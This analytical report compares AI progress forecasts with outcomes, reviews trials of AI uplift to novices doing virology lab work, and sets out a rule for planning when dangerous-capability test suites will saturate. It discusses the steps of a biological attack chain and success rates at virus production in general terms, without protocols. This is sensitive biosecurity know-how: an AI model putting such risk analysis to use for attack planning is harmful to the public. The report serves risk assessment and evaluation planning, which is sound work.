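The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and experts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have known outcomes. The institute also runs a standing panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) give early results from two of the panel's surveys.

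Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the predictions of 421 people whom the website AI Digest surveyed about AI capabilities at the end of 2025. Most respondents with AI experience had five years or less, and half of all respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

Some forecasters have also graded their own predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) scores AI 2027, a detailed scenario that the two published with colleagues in April 2025. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, updated the grade in August 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* looks back at a forecast that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021.

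| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Outcome | The forecast was | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | AI beats people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 | Late 2022 | Too slow | Astral Codex Ten |
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | A rise in AI-written propaganda | Did not materialize | Too fast | Astral Codex Ten |
| Tournament, 2022 | AI gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025: superforecasters 2.3%, experts 8.6% | Gold-level result in July 2025 | Too slow | Forecasting Research Institute |
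| Tournament, 2022 | Scores later reached on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading: superforecasters 7–20%, experts 21–44% | All reached | Too slow | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI Digest survey, for end of 2025 | Cybench (hacking competition tasks): 62% | 82% | Too slow | Epoch AI |
| Same | OSWorld (simple computer use): 60% | 72.6% | Too slow | Epoch AI |
| Same | RE-Bench (machine-learning problems): 1.1 | 1.13 | About right | Epoch AI |
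| Same | FrontierMath (very hard mathematics): 40% | 40.7% | About right | Epoch AI |
| Same | SWE-bench Verified (software repair): 88% | 80.9% | Too fast | Epoch AI |
| Same | OpenAI raises its biological and chemical risk level to High: 30% | It did | Too slow | Epoch AI |
| Same | Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI: $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow | Epoch AI |
| Same | Americans who call technology the country's main problem: 2% | 0.625% | Too fast | Epoch AI |
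| AI 2027, April 2025 | SWE-bench Verified: 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too fast | Lifland and Kokotajlo |
| AI 2027, April 2025 | All quantitative predictions | About 65% of the predicted pace, later about 75% | Too fast | Lifland and Kokotajlo; AI Futures Project |
| Individual forecast, 2025 | 50% time horizon of 8 hours by about April 2026 | About 12 hours in February 2026 | Slightly slow | *AI and Biological Risk* |
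| Panel experts, late 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro Hard (difficult programming): 14% in 2026 | 33% on one problem set | Too slow | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Panel, April–May 2026 | Best 80% time horizon by end of 2026: experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3 hours 6 minutes on May 8 | Probably too slow | Forecasting Research Institute |

In ten of the 17 rows, progress was faster than forecast. In five it was slower, and in two the forecast was about right. The rows overlap, though, and some are much stronger evidence than others.

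### Test scores

The AI Digest survey is a fair test of forecasting, unlike the virology survey, because respondents could see recent scores and had to predict a full year ahead. The log-odds method allows a comparison between its questions by dividing the actual rise in log-odds by the rise that the median respondent predicted. On Cybench, which started at 35 percent, the predicted rise was 1.11 and the actual rise was 2.14, so progress was about 1.9 times as fast as forecast. The ratio is 1.4 for OSWorld, 1.0 for FrontierMath and 0.5 for SWE-bench Verified, using the scores of OpenAI's o3 model as the starting points for the last two. RE-Bench has no ratio because it doesn't use percentages.

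The average of the four ratios is close to 1. People who knew the current scores therefore did not consistently underestimate progress over one year, but their forecast for a single test could easily be off by a factor of two.

Cybench, the only dangerous-capability test in the group, had the largest error. Epoch AI suggests two reasons, based on the few dozen respondents who explained their answers. Some judged by how hard the tasks looked instead of extending the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would invite scrutiny. AISI's cyber trend has also proved too slow, which is another reason for caution about forecasts in this field.

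The overestimate on SWE-bench Verified had the opposite cause. Scores had just jumped from 55 to 72 percent. Some respondents reasoned that scores usually approach the maximum quickly after such a jump, and forecast accordingly, but progress slowed.

The 2022 tournament covered about three years, and its errors were larger. Superforecasters gave the four AI outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, while experts gave them 24.6 percent. All four outcomes depended on how fast language models improved, so it makes more sense to count them as one surprise, to which superforecasters gave about one chance in ten. If the questions were independent, the superforecasters' answers would imply a chance of roughly one in 32,000 that all four would happen.

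The panel's LiveCodeBench forecast was less wrong than it looks. A reader commenting on the institute's post pointed out that the problem set has only 15 problems. The experts forecast 14 percent, or about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five, or 33 percent. With so few problems, that score is compatible with a true ability anywhere from about 15 to 58 percent. The forecast was still too slow, because the question was about the best score on any set, and small sets make a high score more likely. The experts didn't expect 33 percent until the end of 2030, but the result doesn't show that the programming ability they expected in 2030 arrived in 2025.

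### Task length

The panel predicted that the best 80 percent time horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. The institute had told respondents that it was 1.5 hours on April 20, so their forecast implied a doubling every seven months. AISI's fit to METR's data gives a doubling every 4.2 months since late 2024, which would have led to six hours by the end of the year. The experts had the right starting point but predicted a marked slowdown. Less than three weeks after the survey opened, Anthropic's Mythos Preview had achieved most of the increase they expected by the end of the year.

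METR's November update reportedly put GPT-6 Astra's 50 percent horizon at about a work week. *AI and Biological Risk* notes that the 80 percent horizon has historically been about a quarter as long, which gives an estimate of roughly ten hours for Astra. If that estimate is close, models have already passed the eight-hour mark that the median expert expected by 2030 and the median superforecaster by 2028.

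The individual forecast was more accurate because it followed the trend. It started from GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, assumed a doubling every four months, and predicted a horizon of eight hours around April 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours two months earlier, but it was too uncertain to show that the model's true horizon was that long.

A trend line also worked on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of forecasting skill. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* gave the best model a Brier score of 0.101 and superforecasters 0.081 (lower is better), with models improving by 0.016 a year. Extending that trend in a straight line, it projected a tie in late 2026, with a 95 percent interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters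 on ForecastBench* reports that several systems had probably caught up by mid-2026, a little before the projected date. At least one of these systems combines several models, so part of the gain may come from better elicitation. Good Judgment, a company that works with superforecasters, says in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the institute's summary of an earlier survey on this test left out important nuance.

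In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters also failed to beat a rule that just continued the current trend. The institute says this was partly because many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it didn't clearly beat the rule either.

### Use in the world

Forecasts of how people will use AI, or what they will think about it, have more often overestimated the pace of change. Both the use of AI in propaganda and public concern about AI fell short of forecasts. Outside AI, the tournament's participants were also too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

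Revenue is the big exception. AI Digest gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was partly out of date. The correct figure was about $6.4 billion. Respondents typically expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but even tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, far below the actual $30.4 billion, so most of the error came from underestimating growth.

Forecasts of OpenAI's risk levels fall between forecasts of ability and forecasts of use, because the company decides the levels. Respondents gave a 60 percent chance that the cybersecurity level would rise from Low to Medium, 65 percent that the autonomy level would do the same, and 30 percent that biology and chemistry would move to High. These probabilities implied about 1.6 increases, but all three happened. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50 percent each time. The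 largest miss was in biology and chemistry, though three related decisions by one company are weak evidence.

### AI 2027 and other fast forecasts

Lifland and Kokotajlo grade the AI 2027 scenario by pace. If something predicted to take 12 months takes 16, the pace is 75 percent. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reached $500 billion in June. OpenAI reached that figure in October, after about six months instead of two. Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario. The speedup that AI gives to AI research was well behind, mostly because they now think it was smaller to begin with.

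The overall grade depends on the averaging method. Averaging by category gives 58 to 66 percent. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75 percent, but seven of them concern computing power, which the AI Futures Project prefers not to weight so heavily. In August 2026, it raised its estimate to between 70 and 90 percent. It had also dropped the mid-2025 test scores, which the scenario predicted would improve much faster than they did, so the change from 65 to 75 percent doesn't mean progress sped up by that amount.

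In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. But Lifland's own median for a central milestone, an AI that outperforms human programmers, was 2030, about three years later than in the scenario.

*2025 in AI predictions* finds that the public predictions it checked for that year also mostly overestimated AI. It warns of a selection effect, however, since people who expect impressive results soon are more likely to make notable predictions.

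Changes in the forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, are less informative than they seem. *The Most Likely Timeline to AGI* (2026), published on the personal page Futures of Intelligence, gives the site's February 2026 median for "weakly general AI" as February 2028. By late July, Metaculus showed August 2028. The median moved back six months in about five months, which is close to what would happen if forecasters learned nothing new. Someone who thinks an event has the same chance of happening each month, if it hasn't happened yet, will push their median back a month for every month that passes without it. Over the same period, the median for a stricter kind of general AI moved earlier, from July 2033 to October 2032.

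### The biological thresholds

*AI and Biological Risk* gave median dates for when AI would reach three thresholds: late 2025 for helping novices with known biological weapons, late 2026 for helping experts develop new ones, and early 2028 for helping novices develop new ones.

The first date was about right, judging by company decisions. OpenAI moved to High in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 met the standard for helping novices. However, developers also raise their levels as a precaution. OpenAI did not claim definitive evidence for GPT-5, and Anthropic applied its equivalent level, ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4 after finding that it could no longer rule out the risk. The forecast's stricter sign was a trial in which 10 percent of non-experts made influenza virus with AI help. No public result shows this, and the large laboratory trial with novices found less uplift than forecasters expected.

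The second date has only just arrived. Epoch AI said in its review of 2025 that it knew of no model that could produce truly novel threats, but the forecast may be too vaguely worded to score. The third is still open. The 2022 tournament won't help soon either, because most of the biological questions Williams describes in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk* run to 2050. Only 14 of the tournament's participants were specialists in biological risk.

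### Who was most accurate?

Experts did better than superforecasters on the tournament's AI questions, but the two groups were almost equally accurate across all the questions that have resolved. On the panel, superforecasters were slightly more accurate about time horizons. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected transformative machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later. These differences are too small and inconsistent to justify trusting one group over another.

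The pattern by type of question has somewhat better support. Forecasts of cyber ability and task length tended to be too slow, while forecasts of social effects, apart from revenue, tended to be too fast. But most of the evidence comes from 2025 and 2026, when models improved quickly, and a single cause could explain many of the errors. For example, a retrospective quoted in a comment on Lifland and Kokotajlo's post found that an older forecast by Cotra came close on spending and computing costs. But it assumed that algorithms would improve by 30 percent a year, when the figure was about 200 percent, and that made the whole estimate wrong. The AI Futures Project also helped write the review of the AI Digest survey and graded its own scenario, so the people behind these assessments overlap.

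### Questions due around the end of 2026

The panel's experts forecast that the best 80 percent time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 3.4 hours. A central version of AI 2027's timeline implies about 120 hours, or three work weeks. If Astra's horizon is near ten hours, the experts' forecast was too low by a factor of about three, and the scenario's was too high by a factor of about twelve.

AI 2027 also describes a leading company with $55 billion in annualized revenue and a $2.5 trillion valuation in 2026. In January, the AI Futures Project opened a new survey on the year's test scores, revenue, research speedup and public opinion. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) graded ten less formal predictions five months early. AI systems had already solved the hardest problem of the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, but they clearly couldn't yet make an excellent ten-hour text adventure from a one-paragraph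 request.

The record should also include predictions of fast progress that have not yet been resolved. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* expects events to clearly falsify Anthropic's prediction by mid-2027. If it is right, a count of forecasting errors made only in 2026 will miss one of the most prominent overestimates of the pace of progress.

### Adjusting a new forecast

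Forecasters can use this record by projecting a date from the current score and recent trend, then recalculating it at half and twice the pace. If the trend implies that models will match the experts in 24 months, the range is 12 to 48 months.

That range roughly matches the spread of the four AI Digest ratios, which ran from 0.5 to 1.9. If a new test is like a random draw from the same group, there is only a three in five chance that its ratio will fall within that spread. Someone who wants more certainty could use three times the pace and a third of the pace, which gives a range of 8 to 72 months.

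The median forecast should differ from the trend date only for a reason that the trend leaves out. If survey respondents hadn't seen current scores, their estimate should move to the date those scores imply. For cyber tests, putting somewhat more than half the probability before the trend date is reasonable, because several earlier forecasts predicted slower progress than occurred. Past forecasts of social effects give no reason to move dates earlier.

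The forecasters at the AI Futures Project adjust their model's forecasts in different ways. Halstead mostly widens the range of likely dates. He lowered the model's 70 percent chance of automated coding by January 2030 to 60 percent, and its almost 90 percent chance by 2035 to 80 percent. Lifland moves the forecast later to allow for unknown flaws in the model. Kokotajlo moves it one month earlier, because the pace of progress found when AI 2027's predictions were graded points to an earlier date.

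Forecasters who correct for past surprises can overshoot. The same group's timelines lengthened over 2025, and then its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. The respondents who had just seen SWE-bench scores jump overestimated the next year's progress. People also write more about surprises than about accurate forecasts, so the errors readers see are probably larger than average.

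This is a good reason to widen a forecast's range of dates more than to shift it. The right shift also depends on which trend the forecaster used. The 3.6-month doubling time reported in November already includes the fast progress of 2026, so moving the date even earlier would count that progress twice.

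## From a passed test to real-world risk

A correct forecast of when models will match experts on a test doesn't show how much more likely an attack becomes on that date. In biology, high test scores have so far not translated into comparable practical help. In the summer of 2025, soon after o3 outscored most virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, researchers gave it and similar models to novices in a real laboratory. The novices were no more likely to complete the full set of tasks than people who had only the internet.

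### The links between a score and an attack

A biological attacker has to succeed at several steps in turn. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes a chain that runs from a harmful intention through an idea, biological data and a live organism to the organism's release. Sorting the requirements into five links is convenient for judging tests.

| Link | Tests that cover it | What the tests leave out |
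|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Question sets, written procedures, expert red-teaming | Whether a novice would ask the right question or notice a wrong answer |
| Practical skill | Laboratory trials with people; troubleshooting questions in part | Long projects, and work with organisms too dangerous to use in a trial |
| Materials and equipment | Almost none, since trials usually supply them | Buying supplies and setting up a laboratory |
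| Intent | None | How many people would try, which researchers estimate from past attacks |
| Defences | Attempts to get around a model's own safeguards | Screening of DNA orders, police work, public health |

An attack requires every step, so a model's effect depends on which step was stopping people. Suppose 1,000 people want to cause harm, half of them can find the necessary knowledge, and 2 percent of those have the practical skill. That leaves 10 capable people. A model that gave all 1,000 the knowledge would raise the number to 20, while one that instead raised the share with practical skill to 20 percent would raise it to 100.

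The gap between passing a test and carrying out an attack is smaller in cybersecurity than in biology. In cybersecurity, a model can do the work itself, and a cyber range tests its knowledge and skill together, while in biology a person still has to do the lab work.

### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of the practical link, a randomized trial by the nonprofit Active Site. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with at most two weeks of experience in the relevant laboratory methods. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. The researchers assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

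The trial ran from June 26 to August 22, 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. Participants in the model group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Everyone had a four-hour lesson in using language models before being assigned to a group, so the groups differed in access to the models but not in training.

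The tasks modeled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus that can't reproduce on its own. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. The other two were a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid and a final task in measuring RNA. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to work out a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and learn to use the equipment. They could try as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

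Before the trial, the researchers chose completing all three core tasks as the main outcome. Four people in the model group and five in the internet group completed all three. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports the figures for the separate tasks.

| Outcome | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
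| DNA assembly (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

The model group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest, and the model group also succeeded at it about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference in cell culture was significant, with 80 percent of the model group succeeding compared with 63 percent of the other group. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers made several such comparisons and one could easily be significant by chance.

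Hong and colleagues also split the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps. The model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The exception was the final step of DNA assembly, which required producing the correct result.

### What nine successes can and cannot rule out

Nine of the 153 participants succeeded, so one or two lucky people could have reversed the result. If two more people in the model group had finished, its success rate would have been 7.8 percent, higher than the internet group's.

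The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The main result is compatible with models cutting novices' chances by three-quarters or more than doubling them. Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, of 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. At the rate the internet group achieved, a trial of this size had a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

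The trial is much better at excluding large effects. If novices with models had a 27 percent chance of completing the core tasks, four or fewer successes among 77 people would happen about once in a million trials. If they had a 10 percent chance, the same result would happen about one time in nine. So the trial shows that mid-2025 models did not turn a large share of these novices into competent laboratory workers in eight weeks, but it does not rule out a modest improvement.

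To get a more sensitive estimate, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which assumes that how much AI models help on one task is related to how much they help on the others. They estimated that access to AI models multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability that the models helped at all was about 86 percent. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

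The 1.42 estimate is the best available summary of how much these models helped, but the researchers chose the method after seeing how few people had finished. The estimate also describes an average task, but someone who needs to complete a whole sequence depends most on the hardest step.

### The forecasts of the trial

The laboratory result was lower than nearly every group of forecasters expected. Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each group in the laboratory study would complete all three core tasks.

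| | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

These forecasts combine judgments about how well novices do without help and how much a model improves their results. The virologists were far too optimistic about novices, but they expected models to multiply the success rate by only about 1.3, which happens to match the later Bayesian estimate. The superforecasters were nearly right about novices without models, but expected models to double the rate. Their median forecast of 16 percent was still too high, since at that true rate, four or fewer successes would happen only about once in 280 trials.

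Forecasts of test scores predicted slower progress than occurred, but forecasts of uplift erred in the opposite direction. A forecaster who raises forecasts of test scores to correct for this should not do the same to forecasts of uplift.

Three months later, 65 of the respondents answered again, knowing the result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Respondents also estimated what the chance would be if a later trial had a stronger result, with 25 percent of the model group and 5 percent of the internet group succeeding. The median of those estimates was 0.7 percent.

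### Writing a procedure and carrying it out

Results from written tests are very different. The UK AI Security Institute asked people without a scientific background to write a laboratory procedure for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for those using leading models as for those using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

Odds differ from success rates, so the improvement implied by 4.7 times the odds depends on how often the internet group succeeded. If 10 percent of that group had written a feasible procedure, about 34 percent would have done so with a model, and if 30 percent had, about 67 percent would have. Either would be a large effect. The corresponding odds ratio for completing the core tasks in the Active Site trial is 0.78.

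*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found something similar on eight sets of computer-based tasks. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87) and beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert baseline. The models alone often did better than novices using them.

That last finding helps explain why results on written tasks differ from results in the laboratory. On a written task, a novice can copy out the model's answer without understanding it, and anything the novice adds may make it worse. In a laboratory, the novice has to describe a problem accurately, judge whether the advice makes sense, and then carry it out by hand. A written procedure also counts as feasible if no essential part is missing, but an experiment can still fail because someone let a culture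 get contaminated.

Hong and colleagues saw signs of all of this. About 40 percent of the model group never uploaded a photograph, although a picture of the cells might have helped the model find the fault. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because video shows technique better than text does. Over the weeks, people with models came to see them as less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

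### Hands or bad advice?

A later analysis casts doubt on whether the trial proved, as many people thought, that biology depends on tacit knowledge, the kind people learn only by practice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by SecureBio and the think tank RAND, examined the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models.

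The reanalysis focused on DNA assembly. Participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list and a suitable way to join them, which takes no manual skill. In the original analysis, 56 people in the model group had requested the right pieces and only 12 of them went on to succeed, so the manual work looked like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong pieces, then used the wrong ones. By their last attempt, only 29 people were using the right pieces and a method that could work. This raises the success rate at the manual stage from 21 percent (12 of 56) to up to 41 percent (12 of 29).

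Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given wrong advice at this step. They also report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions.

As a rough estimate, if better advice had led all 60 people who requested materials to the right choices, and 41 percent of them had then succeeded, 25 people would have finished the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who found the right answer despite poor advice may also have been more skilled at the hands-on work. Only 18 percent of the model group succeeded at virus production, so better DNA assembly alone could not have raised completion of the core tasks above 18 percent.

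A third possibility is that the participants didn't know how to get the most out of a model. The UK AI Security Institute reports that in its laboratory studies, novices who interacted more with a model were more likely to succeed. In the Active Site trial, heavier use did not predict success at cell culture, but the estimate was so uncertain that the two findings don't necessarily conflict. Heavy use could also be a sign of persistence, which would help novices succeed with or without a model.

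These explanations lead to different forecasts. If manual skill was the obstacle, newer models will help little until people practice more or machines take over the work. If the obstacle was bad advice, uplift should grow as models improve, and scores on knowledge tests are a useful early sign of that growth. If it was inexperience with AI, uplift could grow even with the same models. The reanalysis makes bad advice a more plausible explanation for the DNA assembly results than it was in February, but it doesn't cover virus production, where most people also failed.

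### Turning a result into a risk estimate

Even a clear trial result would leave open how much the danger to the public had increased. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, offers a method for one scenario, in which an individual or a very small group engineers a virus that starts an epidemic. Righetti was later a senior author of the Active Site trial. His model has six inputs:

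1. The number of people at each level of training.
2. The share of them who could make the virus in a laboratory.
3. The share whom defences would stop.
4. The share of capable people who would try in a given year.
5. The chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, which he puts at about 20 percent.
6. The number of deaths if it does, with a central value of 2.5 million.

A trial provides evidence only on the second input. Righetti supposes that a trial finds that models enable an extra 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and that an expert panel judges a model's attack plans to be satisfactory. In his model, the world has about 20 million such graduates, and about 1 percent of them, or 200,000 people, could make such a virus today. If 0.03 per million of those people try each year, there is about one attempt every 170 years. With the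 models, 11 percent of graduates, or 2.2 million people, could do it, and he assumes that the share who try doubles. There would then be an attempt about every eight years, before subtracting any that defences stop.

Total risk rises less steeply than this, because people with doctorates in laboratory biology make about half of today's attempts in his model, and their numbers only double.

| | Today | With the assumed AI help |
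|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of such an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Reviewers' median for the yearly chance | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Reviewers' median for expected deaths | 2,000 | 8,000 |

The ranges in brackets are 90 percent intervals. The reviewers were six subject experts and five superforecasters. Righetti values the extra 12,000 deaths a year at about $100 billion, which would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. All these figures assume that nobody adds further safeguards. Multiplying the central values won't reproduce the totals exactly, probably because he simulated each input over a wide, skewed range.

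The upper end of the estimate with AI help is almost 90 times the lower end, while the assumed change in ability multiplies the risk by only about seven. Most of the uncertainty is about things that no test of a model can measure, such as how many capable people would ever try. The method is good at showing where two people disagree. If one thinks attempts are ten times rarer than the other does, their estimates will differ tenfold whatever the result of the next trial.

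The Active Site result suggests that mid-2025 models were below Righetti's threshold. The group with model access did 1.4 percentage points worse than the internet group, with a 95 percent interval from roughly 10 points worse to 7 points better, which excludes a 10-point gain. Influenza is also harder to make than the virus in the trial, but an attacker could take longer than the trial's eight weeks.

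Righetti estimated a sevenfold increase, while Parry and colleagues' survey respondents estimated a roughly twofold increase if a trial gave a strong result. The two estimates are not directly comparable because the survey asked about all human-caused outbreaks, including laboratory accidents, on which better-equipped novices would have little effect.

### The sceptical review

Peppin and colleagues examined the published evidence up to 2024 and concluded that it didn't support popular fears about AI and biology. Their two arguments concerned the whole chain and the quality of the studies.

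Their first argument is that getting information is an early and fairly easy step, and they found no study connecting better access to it with success at the later steps. Their second is that studies of access to information found little evidence that AI helps. In the earliest studies, small groups of students used chatbots to plan an attack, but nobody compared them with people who had only the internet. A RAND study with 45 participants and an OpenAI study with 100 made that comparison, and neither found a statistically significant benefit. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but did not publish enough detail to judge whether chance could explain the result.

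The second argument is now out of date. The studies that named their models used GPT-4, Claude 3 or chatbots from the same period, all released at least a year before o3. The institute's protocol study and Zhang and colleagues' experiment have since found large, statistically significant benefits on written and computer-based tasks. Also, when a small study finds no effect, that is not strong evidence that there is none.

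The first argument has held up better. Peppin and colleagues asked for evidence on the later steps, and the Active Site trial, which provided some, found much less uplift than the written tests had implied. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has studied Cold War weapons programs, adds that people who need a model's help can't tell when its advice is bad. Righetti replies in the same article that the success of any novices at all should not be dismissed. That is a fair point about how hard the work is, but more of the successful novices were in the group without models, so their success isn't evidence about AI.

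The two sides now disagree less about the facts than about what to assume until better evidence arrives. METR (2026) points out that tests could once rule out dangerous capabilities because models scored below experts, and that they no longer can. A sceptic can answer that losing this proof of safety doesn't show that the models are dangerous. Both are right, and a developer still has to decide whether to build safeguards. Some protection also comes from outside the models. The United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, which would make materials harder to obtain whatever the models can do.

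### Evidence on 2026 models

No published laboratory trial with novices has used models released in 2026. Hindustan Times reported that Active Site planned a second trial for later that year. *Active Site*, a page from the research training program MATS, describes the data the group expects from that trial. Such trials are slow. Active Site's first trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, according to METR, and developers released four leading models while it ran.

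The evidence on newer models is therefore indirect. Hindustan Times reports that in Anthropic's tests, people with doctorates worked faster and wrote better procedures for complex virology experiments with Mythos and Opus models than with the internet. But every procedure contained an error serious enough to make the experiment fail, and the models tended to encourage unworkable ideas. The participants were experts, who should be better than novices at catching mistakes.

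OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces BioBasicsBench, which tests a skill between answering questions and doing experiments. In its 100 tasks, a model interprets raw results from routine laboratory work, including ambiguous images and failed experiments. A better score would suggest that models can give better advice when something goes wrong, but the test doesn't require a person to act on that advice.

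After learning the first trial's result, Parry and colleagues' respondents predicted that 7 percent of a model group would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11 percent by 2030. They made those forecasts before the SecureBio and RAND analysis showed how much bad advice had contributed to the trial's result. A repeat of the same size could hardly distinguish the two forecasts, which differ by about three successes in a group of 77. It would easily detect a jump to 25 percent, or about 19 successes.

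## Estimating how long a test suite will stay useful

AISI spent five months building its Zero Energy range, and Active Site's laboratory trial took more than a year. An evaluator who starts work on a replacement only after the current suite saturates could go without a usable test for that long. To avoid this gap, the evaluator has to estimate how much longer the current suite will stay useful.

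### A planning rule

A simple rule compares the suite's remaining life with the time needed to replace it and act on the results:

remaining life > time to build the replacement + interval between test rounds + time to put safeguards in place

The rule adds the periods together because the steps may have to happen one after another. The evaluator builds the new tests and runs them at the next round, and the results may then show that a model needs stronger safeguards. Those safeguards should be ready before the old suite stops showing that models fall short of the dangerous level.

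Suppose the replacement takes six months to build, test rounds are two months apart, and safeguards take four months. The current suite then needs to stay useful for at least 12 more months. A suite with tasks of different lengths stays useful roughly until models' time horizon reaches its longest task. The time left is the number of doublings needed to reach that length multiplied by the doubling time.

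The Decoder reports that in Lyptus Research's study of hacking ability, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded half the time on tasks that take experts about three hours. The longest task in AISI's suite takes 12 hours, two doublings above that. These numbers are good enough for an example, but a real plan should take both from the same suite.

| Doubling time | Remaining life | Is the 12-month need met? |
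|---|---|---|
| 8 months (AISI, November 2025) | 16 months | Yes, with 4 months to spare |
| 5.7 months (Lyptus, since 2024) | 11.4 months | No, by less than a month |
| 4.7 months (AISI, February 2026) | 9.4 months | No, by 2.6 months |

AISI's suite reached its limit by May 2026, about three months after the release of Opus 4.6 and sooner than any of these estimates. One-year forecasts of test scores have been wrong by up to a factor of about two, so a cautious developer might plan for progress at twice the trend rate. Two doublings would then take 4.7 months instead of 9.4.

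An evaluator can also use the rule to decide when to start work on the replacement. At 4.7 months per doubling, 12 months is about 2.6 doublings, so work has to start when the horizon reaches two hours. At eight months per doubling, work can wait until the horizon is a little over four hours.

An evaluator who has missed that point can still save time if the developer starts on the safeguards without waiting for the new results. The time needed then falls to eight months: six to build the tests and up to two until the next round. That fits within 9.4 months, but the developer may pay for safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary.

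Twelve hours is also a generous limit for AISI's suite, because it has so few long tasks. With a limit of eight hours, the suite would last about 11 more months at the slower of AISI's two paces and under seven at the faster one, both short of the 12 months needed.

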